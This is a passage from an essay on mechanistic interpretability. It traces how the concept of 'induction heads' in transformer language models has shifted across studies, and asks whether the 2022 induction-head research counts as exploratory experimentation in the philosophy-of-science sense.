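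## Heads that match more than exact tokens, and the changing meaning of the term

In a toy task, researchers can usually point to the weights to show what they mean by an induction head, but in a large language model they have to rely on a test, and different tests pick out different heads. The meaning of the term has shifted as research moved from small models to large ones, so two papers on induction heads may now be about different things.

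### From a cluster of features to a test

The name "induction head" refers to inductive reasoning, here the inference that B will probably follow A again because it did before. Elhage and colleagues first used the name for heads that shared both a mechanism and a behaviour. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads only by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, dropping the features that require reading the weights.

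This let researchers look for induction heads in any model whose activations they can record, at any size and at any point in training, but the name stopped implying a mechanism. It now covers heads that match through a previous-token head, heads in GPT-2 that seem to use pointer arithmetic, and heads that compare several preceding tokens, which Olsson and colleagues say they often saw in fuzzy form. Theorists still use the older sense. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, for example, introduces induction heads as a mechanism in two-layer transformers.

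Using random tokens also limits which heads the test can find. A random sequence has no meaning, so a head that matches only by meaning will score badly. Under the 2022 definition, a head that translates counts as an induction head only if it also copies random tokens.

The scores form a continuum, so researchers have to choose a cut-off, and their choices have differed widely. Şahin and colleagues counted heads whose prefix-matching score ever passed 0.8. Xu required 50 times the attention that an arbitrary position would get. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads in each model. A rule based on rank always labels some heads as induction heads, even if the model has no good ones. A top-2% rule would have selected two or three heads from each of Şahin and colleagues' models, although 12 heads passed 0.8 in the ordinary model and only one in the HAPAX model.

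### Heads that match but do not copy

A few heads in the larger 2022 models meet only half of the definition, with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. Olsson and colleagues call these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and don't count them as induction heads.

The name implies slightly more than the copying score measures. To compute the score, Olsson and colleagues give the model 25 random tokens and convert the head's output directly into changes in the logits. They keep only the tokens whose logits the head raises by more than the average, calculate the attended token's share of that increase, and rescale it so that −1 means the head raises only other tokens and 1 means it raises only the attended one. A negative score therefore shows that the head mostly promotes other tokens, but not that it lowers the attended token's logit, because the calculation discards every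 decrease.

Şahin and colleagues found heads that lower the probability of the token induction would predict, even in their ordinary model. Such a head could reduce the errors that induction causes, such as predicting "Dursley" where the text has "Potter". Nobody has shown that the heads in the 2022 models do this.

Many later studies rank heads by attention alone, including those by Crosbie and Shutova and by Yin and Steinhardt. Saanum and colleagues also did this, comparing each head's attention with an ideal induction pattern. A list made this way can include anti-copying heads. Removing those would strengthen copying and partly hide the damage from removing the heads that copy.

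### Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

The fourth of the 2022 arguments is an attempt to show that heads which pass the random-token test can also do more abstract things. Olsson and colleagues describe three heads from their 40-layer model:

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
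| Template matching | 8 in the table, 26 in the text | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal copying head behaves as expected from the definition. On the *Harry Potter* paragraph, it predicts repeated names, the phrase "a small son", and whole sentences when the researchers append a second copy of them.

For the translation head, Olsson and colleagues used a sentence about a temple in English, French and German. As the model reads the French version, the head attends to the English word whose translation should come next, and it does the same for German. Its attention moves through the earlier sentence roughly in step with the current one, but departs from this pattern where the word order differs between languages or the words are split into different numbers of tokens.

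The head doesn't always raise the right translation directly. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output first. That would help explain the copying score of 0.20, since the score counts only direct effects on the logits. The score may also be low because they forgot to put a start marker before the random tokens when they measured copying, and they say some heads get anomalously low scores without one. Even so, 0.20 is clear evidence of some copying, because a head that raised the 25 tokens indiscriminately would score far below zero.

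The template-matching head worked on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". The label depends on the categories of both words:

- month and animal: 0
- month and fruit: 1
- color and animal: 2
- color and fruit: 3

At each colon, the head should attend to an earlier line of the same type. After "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "gray bird", even though "gray bird" shares a word with it. Across a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to correct positions. The paper gives no baseline, but a head that spread its attention evenly over earlier lines would get about 25%, because the templates are random and about a quarter of those lines are of the right type.

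Earlier layers probably work out the categories, and the head then looks for a match. The head's query comes from the vector at the colon, so that vector must already contain something like "month, then animal". This fits one of the two explanations Olsson and colleagues offer for why the same heads copy both literally and abstractly. In that explanation, a head copies literally when it reads raw tokens and more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers. Their other suggestion is that literal copying is a special case of a general algorithm, just as copying English is translating English into English.

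The conflicting layer numbers matter because Olsson and colleagues claim that "the exact same head in the same layer" passes the test and does the abstract task. If the scores came from a head in layer 8 and the template matching from a head in layer 26, the example would not support that claim. They do report that the layer-26 head scores highly on the random-token test, so a misprint is more likely than a mix-up. Both versions of the paper contain the discrepancy.

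### Possibility and frequency

The three examples show that a head can pass the random-token test and also translate or match templates, but not how many induction heads do so. If 100 of the model's 1,600 heads passed the test, the examples would look the same whether all 100 could do abstract matching or only these two could.

The way the example heads were chosen also makes it hard to generalise from them. According to the paper's list of contributions, Chris Olah found the heads and designed the template task. Searching 1,600 heads for interesting behaviour tends to turn up extreme cases. Olsson and colleagues report "many examples" of induction heads that translate, but give no count. To estimate how common such heads are, they could have measured every head above a fixed cut-off on the same translation task. They could also have checked how many of the heads that help with translation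 pass the random-token test.

They also did not remove these heads, so it isn't known how much the model's translations depend on them. They graded their argument as "plausibility", which seems right.

### How many models have them

Tom Lieberum's replication, which Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, was the first sign that the behavioural test would work on other people's models. The heads he found in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo are mostly in the middle layers or later. In head 20 of layer 21 in GPT2-XL, and head 0 of layer 12 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, almost every token in a repeated *Harry Potter* paragraph attends to the token that followed it in the first copy.

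These examples come from ordinary prose, where a head might find the right word without induction, though that is unlikely when nearly every token attends to exactly the right place. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of pointer arithmetic in the same model, GPT-2, so Lieberum may have replicated the behaviour in heads that don't share the mechanism described in 2021.

Later researchers have found heads that pass some version of the test in Pythia, OLMo, Llama, InternLM2 and Qwen models. Saanum and colleagues worked mainly with three Qwen2.5 models and reproduced their results in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Qwen3. Different developers trained these models on different text, so the behaviour itself is one of the best-replicated findings in the field. The rank-based studies are weaker evidence for this than they seem, for the reason given above.

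Saanum and colleagues distinguish static induction heads, which attend more or less equally to all tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token, from adaptive ones, which learn from the context which of those tokens to prefer. The static heads are in earlier layers than the adaptive ones. For example, one text mentions San Antonio, the Alamo, San Francisco and the Golden Gate bridge, then returns to the Alamo and ends with "San". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 3 of layer 19 attends more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while head 3 of layer 2 attends about equally to both. The researchers report the same pattern over 32 such prompts.

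To find the source of the difference, they trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the outputs of other heads to detect whether the current chunk of a random sequence was of the same type as the one before. For several heads, the probes were right more than 90% of the time. One of these heads attends to the previous token and another to several preceding tokens. Static and adaptive heads may therefore apply the same matching rule to different inputs. A head in layer 19 can match on a summary of the recent text assembled by earlier heads, while a head in layer 2 has little to match on except the last token.

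### Separate heads for tokens and for words

Translating by copying one token at a time is awkward because a word and its translation may not match token for token. The French for "potatoes" may take four tokens and the English two. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) proposed that language models have a second set of heads that copy whole words. They took the idea from psychology. Some people with brain injuries can no longer read letter by letter but still grasp meanings, such as a patient who read CANARY aloud as "parrot".

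To find such heads, they tested every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b as follows:

1. Write a prompt of random tokens followed by a multi-token word, such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Then repeat the random tokens, so that the word should come next.
2. Make a corrupted copy in which the first half consists of different tokens, so that there is nothing to copy.
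3. Record the head's output at the last repeated random token of the intact prompt, and insert it at the same place in the corrupted one.
4. Measure how much more probable the word's *second* token becomes.

concept-copying score = average over 1,024 names of (probability of the second token with the insertion − probability without it)

A head that copies one token at a time would promote "w" at that position. If "ax" becomes more likely one step later, the head has probably passed on the whole word. The token-copying score uses the same procedure with random tokens in place of the word and measures the first token. The researchers also measured the second token of random sequences, where the largest effects were at most a third as large as for real words, so the heads weren't simply copying several tokens at once.

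Few heads ranked near the top on both scores, and the scores didn't correlate. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. When "windowpane" is the next word to copy, token heads attend to "window", while concept heads attend to "ane", the end of the word, where earlier research suggests that models store its meaning.

Feucht and colleagues then removed each group of heads and gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate or alter. The results for Llama-2-7b were:

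| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

Either group of heads can copy English words, so removing one group leaves the other able to copy them. Llama-3 and OLMo-2 behaved similarly, but removing token heads from Pythia gave less clear results. The separation between the groups was weaker for single-token words, where token heads may help with meaning.

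Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence instead of copying it exactly when 32 token heads were removed. Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a Python loop, wrote a list comprehension instead. The researchers also took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then often gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads changed the language but kept the meaning. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted if it contained the correct string or the correct string contained it, but this can't easily explain why the two groups of heads had opposite effects.

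In 2022, Olsson and colleagues showed that one head could both continue random sequences and translate, but Feucht and colleagues later found that different heads usually do these two tasks. One exception is head 2 of layer 11 in Llama-2-7b, which has the third-highest token-copying score and also attends to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word. But the random-token test would have missed most of the heads that matter for translation.

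How the two groups develop is less clear. Some of the strongest concept heads in OLMo-2 had high token-copying scores earlier in training, which suggests that they began as token heads, but the pattern was not as clear in Pythia.

### Semantic induction heads

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, extended the term further. They looked for heads that attend to one word and raise the probability of a related word that appeared earlier in the text. When such a head attends to "pen", for instance, it might promote "nice", which describes the pen, or "writing", which is the pen's purpose.

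For each head, they measured how much of its upward push on earlier tokens went to the related one:

relation index = q(related token) / sum of q over all earlier tokens

Here q is the probability the head's output gives to a token, minus the average probability over the earlier tokens, with negative values set to zero. Suppose a head attending to "pen" gives 0.12 to "nice", 0.02 to "pen", 0.01 to "for" and 0.09 to "writing". The average is 0.06, so q is 0.06 for "nice" and 0.03 for "writing", and the index for "nice" is 0.06/0.09, or 0.67.

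In InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads, the best heads had an index of nearly 0.3 for the link between a verb and its subject or object. When the researchers replaced the related word with an arbitrary one, the index stayed below 0.1. Between 5 and 15 heads encoded each of seven relations in scientific abstracts, such as "part of" and "used for".

Ren and colleagues also trained a 20-layer model and concluded that these semantic heads play a crucial role in in-context learning, because some of them developed when the model began to solve few-shot classification tasks, after about 4 billion tokens. Other semantic heads began to develop at the start of training, and the researchers linked those to the fall in loss, which also began then. This evidence is weak, because heads and abilities both appear at various times and some will coincide. The researchers did not test the connection by removing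 heads. They also found that some heads' copying scores fell once the few-shot ability appeared, which is more interesting because Yin and Steinhardt later saw induction scores fall in heads that became function-vector heads.

By the 2022 definition, a semantic induction head is not necessarily an induction head, because it doesn't have to find an earlier copy of the current token and it promotes a different token from the one it attends to.

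### Whether the term still names one kind of thing

The variants differ in what they match and in what they promote:

| Type of head | What it looks for | What it promotes | Meets the 2022 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction, static or adaptive | What followed the current token, or the current token in a similar context | The attended token | Yes |
| Anti-copying | What followed the current token | Mostly other tokens | No |
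| Concept induction | The end of the word that should come next | The whole word, possibly in another language | Some do |
| Semantic induction | A word with a particular relation to another | The other word | Not required |

Feucht and colleagues mention other names in the literature, including n-gram heads, which match longer stretches of text, and symbolic induction heads, which they consider the same as function-vector heads.

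Token induction heads are a reasonably well-defined kind. They have one characteristic behaviour, which appears in every family of models that researchers have checked. In small models, where researchers can read the mechanism from the weights, identifying heads by behaviour or by mechanism gives much the same set. Like pumps, they are defined by what they do, and more than one mechanism can do it. Concept heads can reasonably be considered a related kind, since they also find the corresponding point in an earlier passage and retrieve what comes next. Semantic induction heads have little in common with either kind except the name.

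The 2022 thesis was about fuzzy matching, so whether it is true depends partly on what "induction head" means. Most of the later evidence against it, including the HAPAX results and Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, concerns heads that pass the random-token test. A defender of the thesis could reply that concept heads are induction heads too, and that those experiments left them in place. Feucht and colleagues come close to this position in arguing that concept heads may matter more widely for in-context learning than token heads do.

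The reply is fair as long as the wider category still has a test that a head can fail, such as the concept-copying score. Without one, any head that fetches something relevant from earlier text would count as an induction head. Since only attention heads move information between positions, the thesis that induction heads produce in-context learning would then be true of every transformer by definition.

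## Was the induction-head work exploratory experimentation?

Researchers revised what they meant by an induction head as their experiments went on. Most philosophers who write about exploratory experimentation would expect this, because they count new or revised concepts among its results. It is harder to say whether the work as a whole was exploratory, because philosophers disagree about what that means and the work had changed character by the time Olsson and colleagues published it.

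Nobody seems to have published an answer. The nearest discussion is *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Carlos Zednik and Hannes Boelsen. They describe how medical researchers can use techniques for explaining AI models to refine the phenomenon they study and to find starting points for research on its causes. Those researchers use the network to explore something else, whereas the induction-head researchers explored the network itself. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that philosophers should help the field clarify its concepts and refine its methods. This section's application of the exploration criteria to induction heads therefore seems to be original, and it rests only on the reasons given here.

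### From a bump to six arguments

Olsson and colleagues included an unusually detailed statement of who did what, which records some of the order of discovery. Chris Olah started with the bump in a two-layer model's loss, looked at the tokens whose loss changed most, and from there arrived at in-context learning. Catherine Olsson then did most of the research, including many rounds of experiments that the paper leaves out. Dario Amodei suggested presenting the case as a series of arguments, which he refined in conversation with Olah, Olsson and Nelson Elhage.

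The statement gives no dates, but it lists Amodei's suggestion under writing, not research, so the six arguments are probably a way of arranging evidence that the group mostly already had. The arrangement also seems to have changed, because the translating and template-matching heads appear in the published paper's fourth argument, while the statement assigns them to "Claim 2" and the section on mechanism places them in "Argument 2".

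The record doesn't show whether Olah saw the bump before or after his colleagues found induction heads in the weights. Elhage and colleagues published their analysis on 22 December 2021, eleven weeks before the second paper. They said that induction heads could explain in-context learning in small models, and they announced a paper that would show the concept to be at least partly relevant to much larger ones, so the two projects must have overlapped. If the heads were found first, Olah had a candidate explanation when he looked at the bump. Otherwise, he was already asking about the bump when the heads were found.

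In either case, his question about which tokens changed most was open. The answer could have been numbers, punctuation, rare names or code, and each would have suggested a different kind of learning. This episode looks more like exploration than any other on record.

The published paper reverses the order of discovery. It starts with the jump in the in-context learning score, then compares individual tokens to strengthen the connection "a little more". In their survey, Barez and colleagues explain the circuit first, then cite the ablations, and mention the sudden appearance of the heads last. This order is easier to follow, but it obscures how the heads were found, much as Ampère's later write-ups obscured his first three weeks of work.

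### What the researchers varied

The 2022 study varied many conditions but left out some that later turned out to matter. The table lists the main conditions and what the study or later work found about each.

| Condition | Varied in 2022? | Its role, as far as anyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | Yes, from 1 to 40 | A second attention layer is indispensable in ordinary transformers |
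| Keys that include the preceding token | Yes, with smeared keys | Can replace the second layer |
| MLP layers | Yes | Not needed |
| Number of parameters | Yes | Little effect on the score or on when the heads form |
| Training text | Two datasets | Reliable repetition is indispensable |
| Batch size | Not in the small models | Modifies when the heads form |
| Context length | No | Modifies when the heads form |
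| Random seed | No | Little effect on when the heads form, in later runs |
| Vocabulary size | No | Unknown; a toy task suggests that a larger one delays the heads |

The comparison between small and full-scale models is less controlled than the table suggests, because several conditions changed at once. The full-scale models trained on an improved version of the text. Some of their heads are also "local", meaning they can attend only to tokens within a fixed distance, and the description of the small models mentions no such heads. Ampère tried to change one thing at a time, and Olsson and colleagues could do this within the small series, where models with and without MLP layers have the same width, number of heads per layer and training schedule.

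Steinle's distinction between indispensable and modifying conditions fits the smeared-key experiment best. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* calls the absence of a phase change in one-layer models "pretty weak evidence", since such models could differ from deeper ones in many ways. Smeared keys gave a one-layer model access to the preceding token, which a second layer normally provides, and the phase change appeared. That access is therefore the indispensable condition, and a second layer is only the usual way to provide it. Ampère did something similar when he used the astatic needle to remove the earth's influence and keep only what the effect required.

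They did not separate the conditions in the training text in the same way. Switching from a mixture to books alone showed that the phase change doesn't depend on one particular corpus, but it couldn't show which feature of text is necessary. Tom Lieberum commented on the paper that a model had easily learned induction on synthetic data with a context of only four tokens. He thought that the minimum length was a property of the data and depended on how useful induction is there, though he doubted that the question was worth much to interpretability. Aoyama and colleagues later found that induction heads fail to form on natural text with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which fits his view of the minimum length. Systematically varying repetition revealed the boundary three years later.

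### Rules, concepts and a simplified arrangement

The study's main result can be stated in the if-then form that Steinle looks for. If a transformer's heads can attend to tokens according to what came before each one, and its training text contains repetition, then its in-context learning score jumps early in training, when induction heads form. The condition about repetition comes from the later work.

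Olsson and colleagues also report regularities they could not explain, under the heading "Unexplained Curiosities". One is that the score stays nearly constant after the phase change. Another is that the order of large and small models, ranked by how fast their loss falls during training, reverses at the phase change, though the paper contradicts itself about which group is faster beforehand. These findings would have been of little use in a study designed only to support a thesis.

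Whether the work produced new concepts depends on the stage. In 2021, the researchers formed the concept of an induction head from a cluster of features they had not expected to find together. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) attributes part of the concept's success to the researchers describing what the heads do with sequences of tokens, the units the model itself works on, rather than starting from an abstract human category and looking for its counterpart in the network.

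Earlier researchers had seen similar patterns without the concept of an induction head. In translation and speech recognition systems, attention often falls on the word or sound that the system is about to translate or transcribe. Olsson and colleagues recognised in retrospect that these patterns resembled their translation head. They add that the usual diagrams hide the resemblance because they label each step with the token the system produces, not the token it has just read. Suppose a system has read "the", is about to produce "cat", and attends to the French "chat". Labelled "cat", the step looks like a match between a word and its translation, but labelled "the", it shows attention to the word that came after the earlier "le", which is the induction pattern. Ampère's imaginary person was a comparable change in description, which revealed a regularity in observations of the compass needle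 that others already had.

The new concept also gave Olsson and colleagues a way to classify an earlier anomaly. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020 that one-layer transformers do not follow the same scaling laws (smooth relations between a model's loss and its size, data and computation) as deeper ones. Olsson and colleagues think it plausible that this is because one-layer transformers lack induction heads.

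The 2022 study refined this concept and added others, such as the phase change. The researchers could already describe what they were studying in terms of loss, layers, heads and tokens, and they had taken their measure of in-context learning from earlier work. They therefore did not face the difficulty that Steinle thinks typical, in which nobody can describe the phenomenon properly.

The simplified arrangements are easy to identify, but they came unusually early. Ampère first varied a more complicated arrangement and so found out what to remove. Elhage and colleagues started with the simplest possible transformers and planned to work upwards. They left out MLP layers partly because attention was easier to treat alone, and partly because they had had "much less success" in understanding MLP layers. That was a sensible way to start, but they were not removing a known disturbance, because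 nobody yet knew how much MLP layers contribute to in-context learning. The repeated random text is closer to the astatic needle, since it removes every clue except the repetition, and the researchers introduced it to check a guess they had formed from ordinary prose.

### Aims and thoroughness

If an experiment's aim determines whether it is exploratory, as Beauchemin and Staley think, then the two papers differ. Elhage and colleagues wanted to discover simple patterns or frameworks that might later apply to larger models. They didn't say which patterns, and a wide range of findings would have satisfied them. Olsson and colleagues state a much narrower goal, which is to provide evidence that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally.

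By Feest and Devezer's standard, the exploration in the 2022 study was good in some respects. The researchers measured every snapshot of every model in the same way and reported results that did not fit. In small models, they also checked the behavioural scores against the weights, which is the kind of cross-check Burian found in Brachet's work. The exploration was weaker in other respects, because the researchers chose the three heads from the largest model for being striking and trained each model once. Readers also can't tell whether the rounds of experiments left out of the paper agreed with it.

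### The case against

A critic could grant the variation, the regularities and even the new concept, and still deny that this was exploratory experimentation in any interesting sense. Olsson and colleagues began their survey with a mathematical framework that had already shaped most of their instruments. They could remove a head's output while freezing all attention patterns only because the framework separates the calculation of where a head attends from that of what it passes on. The test on the weights and the reasoning behind smeared keys come from the same framework.

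The framework also determined some results in advance. A proof had already shown that one ordinary layer cannot do induction, so there was little to discover when the survey's one-layer models, which served as controls, formed no induction heads. The critic could add that the researchers changed the definition of an induction head to make their hypothesis testable in large models. Even the headings state conclusions, and each of the six arguments comes with a table showing how well it supports the same two claims.

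The smeared-key experiment is the critic's best example. Olsson and colleagues set out what they expected if induction heads were the main source of in-context learning, and if they were one of several. A one-layer smeared-key model with no phase change would have counted against the claim that they were the main source. Ampère's experiment with two spirals of wire, which Steinle places after the exploratory phase, has the same logic.

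The objection is right about this experiment, which could have failed, and about the 2022 paper as written. It is somewhat unclear how far in advance the prediction came, because the only evidence is the paper itself, which appeared after the result. The prediction is also hedged for deeper models, where the phase change "perhaps might happen earlier".

The critic's point about the framework goes too far, though. The framework describes what a model with given weights computes. It doesn't predict which weights training will produce, when, or how suddenly, so it didn't predict the bump in the loss. Olsson and colleagues say that one might naively have expected in-context learning to improve gradually during training and to be greater in larger models, but they found neither. The proof about one-layer models rules out only one outcome, and Waters allows theory to do that in an exploratory experiment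 as long as the range of possible findings stays wide.

### Exploration followed by a test

The induction-head work is best described as partly exploratory and partly hypothesis testing. The researchers took small models apart to see what they contained, noticed an unexplained bump in the training loss, and asked an open question about it. The answer suggested a hypothesis, which they tested by removing heads and altering the architecture. After 2022, other groups continued both kinds of work. Aoyama and colleagues mapped the conditions under which the heads form, while Yin and Steinhardt, and Şahin and colleagues, tested what the heads are needed for.

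Each reading commits its defender to a view of exploration:

- Someone who calls the whole project exploratory needs Waters's or Franklin's tolerance for theory, or Elliott's broad category, and has to explain away the smeared-key prediction.
- Someone who denies that any of it was exploratory needs Mättig's rule that there must be no theory of the target, and must count the mathematical framework as such a theory.
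- The mixed reading needs only Steinle's remark that the two styles lie on a spectrum and that a researcher can move quickly between them.

Beauchemin and Staley's account improves on a simple sequence of two stages. They treat any large inquiry as containing smaller ones with their own aims, so a test can include exploration and exploration can include tests. For example, Olsson and colleagues ablated heads to test whether induction heads account for the in-context learning score. Because they ablated every head at every snapshot, not only the suspected ones, they also found the late-forming head in the six-layer model that has a similar effect to an induction head but is not one. The same procedure served as both test and exploration, and only the researchers' question differed.

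Other philosophers describe such research without dividing exploration from testing. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook, in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), argue that AI researchers should use coordinated discovery strategies from the life sciences to find out how a trained system is organised. Marcin Rabiza names three such strategies: decomposition, localization and recomposition. Multiplying out a small model into paths is a clear case of decomposition, and ablation is a way to localize a function. The nearest example of recomposition is Redwood's test with idealised attention patterns.

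These strategies describe the daily work well, but they apply equally to searching for an explanation and to checking it. They therefore do not separate the evidence that suggested a hypothesis from the evidence that could have refuted it, a distinction that a reader of the 2022 paper needs. The coincidence in training is mostly evidence of the first kind, since its discovery prompted the thesis, while the smeared-key results and the ablations are mostly tests that the thesis could have failed.

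### An object with nothing hidden

Ampère could not look inside the wire, but researchers studying a transformer can read every weight and activation, rerun it on the same text, and remove one component while leaving the rest alone. They can also build variants of the model for an experiment, as Olsson and colleagues did with smeared keys.

It makes sense to speak of exploring a neural network, even though people built it and can inspect it completely, because no one chose its individual weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes neural networks as formal systems that are grown and that researchers have to study empirically, by conjecture and refutation. Although all 13 billion parameters of the largest 2022 model were available, Olsson and colleagues could not identify an induction head by reading them.

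The criteria about theory apply differently to a transformer than to Franklin's example of a microarray. Background theory is fairly easy to separate from theory of the target there, because the chemistry behind the microarray concerns the instrument, while the biologist is studying a disease. The mathematics of a transformer describes the target itself, and the description is exact for the simplified attention-only models because it only rewrites the model's definition. Mättig's question, whether the researchers had a theory of the target, therefore has no single answer. Elhage and colleagues had a complete theory of how a small model with known weights turns tokens into predictions, but no theory of what weights training would produce.

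Generalising from one transformer is harder than generalising from one wire was for Ørsted in 1820. He tried wires of different metals and found that it made little difference, but a researcher who finds a circuit in one transformer can't assume that the next one has it. Olsson and colleagues discuss this as the question of universality, whether different networks develop the same features and circuits. They repeat a comparison from the earlier Circuits project on vision models, that if every species had an unrelated anatomy, it would make sense to study only humans and a few domestic animals.

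Researchers have found the characteristic behaviour of induction heads in nearly all the models they have tested, but the heads' importance varies. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that their results challenge strong versions of the universality hypothesis, because the importance of induction heads relative to function-vector heads changes with model size. Varying conditions establishes a regularity only for the range tested. Because language models are artefacts, people keep building new ones that may fall outside that range.

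### A norm for inconclusive evidence

Olsson and colleagues expected indirect evidence to become common in interpretability, and they also wanted "a norm of reporting it even when it is not fully conclusive". They reported their own results partly so that later work could build on them and establish the claim more firmly.

They followed the norm by grading their arguments and describing rival explanations next to the evidence. Following an earlier experiment by the online journal *Distill*, they also invited comments from outside researchers working on induction heads. They published the replications by Redwood and Lieberum with the paper. A change log records later corrections.

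These grades are more informative than the "exploratory" label that psychologists are supposed to give unplanned analyses. They show how much the authors think an analysis supports each claim, not just when the researcher thought of it. Readers can also dispute individual grades in the table, as in earlier sections.

The grades have weaknesses too. The paper does not explain what separates "medium" from "strong", and each entry combines the strength of an argument with its type, as in "Medium, Correlational". The prose is also less consistent than the tables. For the same broad hypothesis about transformers, the introduction describes "preliminary and indirect evidence", whereas the main part opens by saying that the lines of evidence together make "a relatively strong, though not conclusive, case". Readers can therefore cite the paper for either a firm or a cautious claim.

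How well the norm works depends on readers, and later descriptions often dropped the hedging. Barez and colleagues are more careful, saying that ablations show induction heads supporting in-context learning in the attention-only model and that the induction mechanism is more complex in larger models. The norm probably does more good than harm, since the grades made it easy for later researchers to see that the thesis about large models had the least support, and several of them tested it.

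### Whether exploration lowers the standard

In one philosophical tradition, whether the work counts as exploratory is irrelevant to its causal claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* explains that many twentieth-century philosophers separated conceiving an idea from justifying it. They thought conceiving an idea was a leap of insight that no method governs, and that only justification had rules. On this view it doesn't matter that Olah reached his hypothesis through a bump in a curve, because the hypothesis has to pass the same tests as any other.

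Steinle thinks the distinction is of little value for the formation of concepts, a long process with its own standards. Beauchemin and Staley add that an inquiry can produce useful things besides true statements, including concepts, and that researchers can justify a concept by showing that it serves later inquiry. By that standard the concept of an induction head is justified, because researchers have used it to design training methods, date events in training and find other kinds of head. These uses don't depend on whether induction heads produce most in-context learning.

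For claims about the world, Beauchemin and Staley do allow exploration a somewhat looser standard. When physicists search for one predicted particle, they have to control the risk of a false discovery very strictly. When they search for anything unexpected, they give more weight to the risk of missing something. The corresponding claim in the induction-head work is that something important involving repeated text happens early in training. Missing a phase change would have harmed the field more than a false alarm, which would have been easy to correct, so it was reasonable to publish on moderate evidence.

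The same reasoning doesn't extend to "induction heads produce the majority of in-context learning", which is a specific causal claim about a share. Someone who relies on it to monitor only induction heads risks a different error, which is missing other mechanisms if the claim is wrong. Millière and Buckner connect the interventionist methods of interpretability to philosophical work on causal explanation, in which, roughly, changing a cause would change its effect. That requirement applies however researchers came to suspect the cause. Nobody intervened on the large 2022 models, so the evidence for the causal claim there was indirect, whether or not the research counts as exploratory.

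Researchers need to be cautious about structures they find by observation, as an earlier case shows. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, describes neurons in image models that respond only to one class of object. These neurons seemed a promising way to understand the network but turned out to be a side effect of training. The paper treats induction heads as a success for the study of training, and says that later results have deepened and complicated their link to in-context learning.

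Exploration also has its own demanding standard, which the 2022 study did not fully meet. In Beauchemin and Staley's example, physicists who search without a target have to show that they would have found a new signal if the data they examined had contained one. The equivalent for the 2022 thesis would be a reason to believe that the survey would have revealed another mechanism if one had formed during the phase change. In the small models, ablating every head gave some protection against missing one. In the full-scale models, Olsson and colleagues scored heads for copying, prefix matching and attention to the previous token, and computed the weight-based test for prefix matching. These measures all test for induction or part of its circuit, so a head that carried a summary of the task would have gone unnoticed. Researchers identified such heads the following year by measuring something else.
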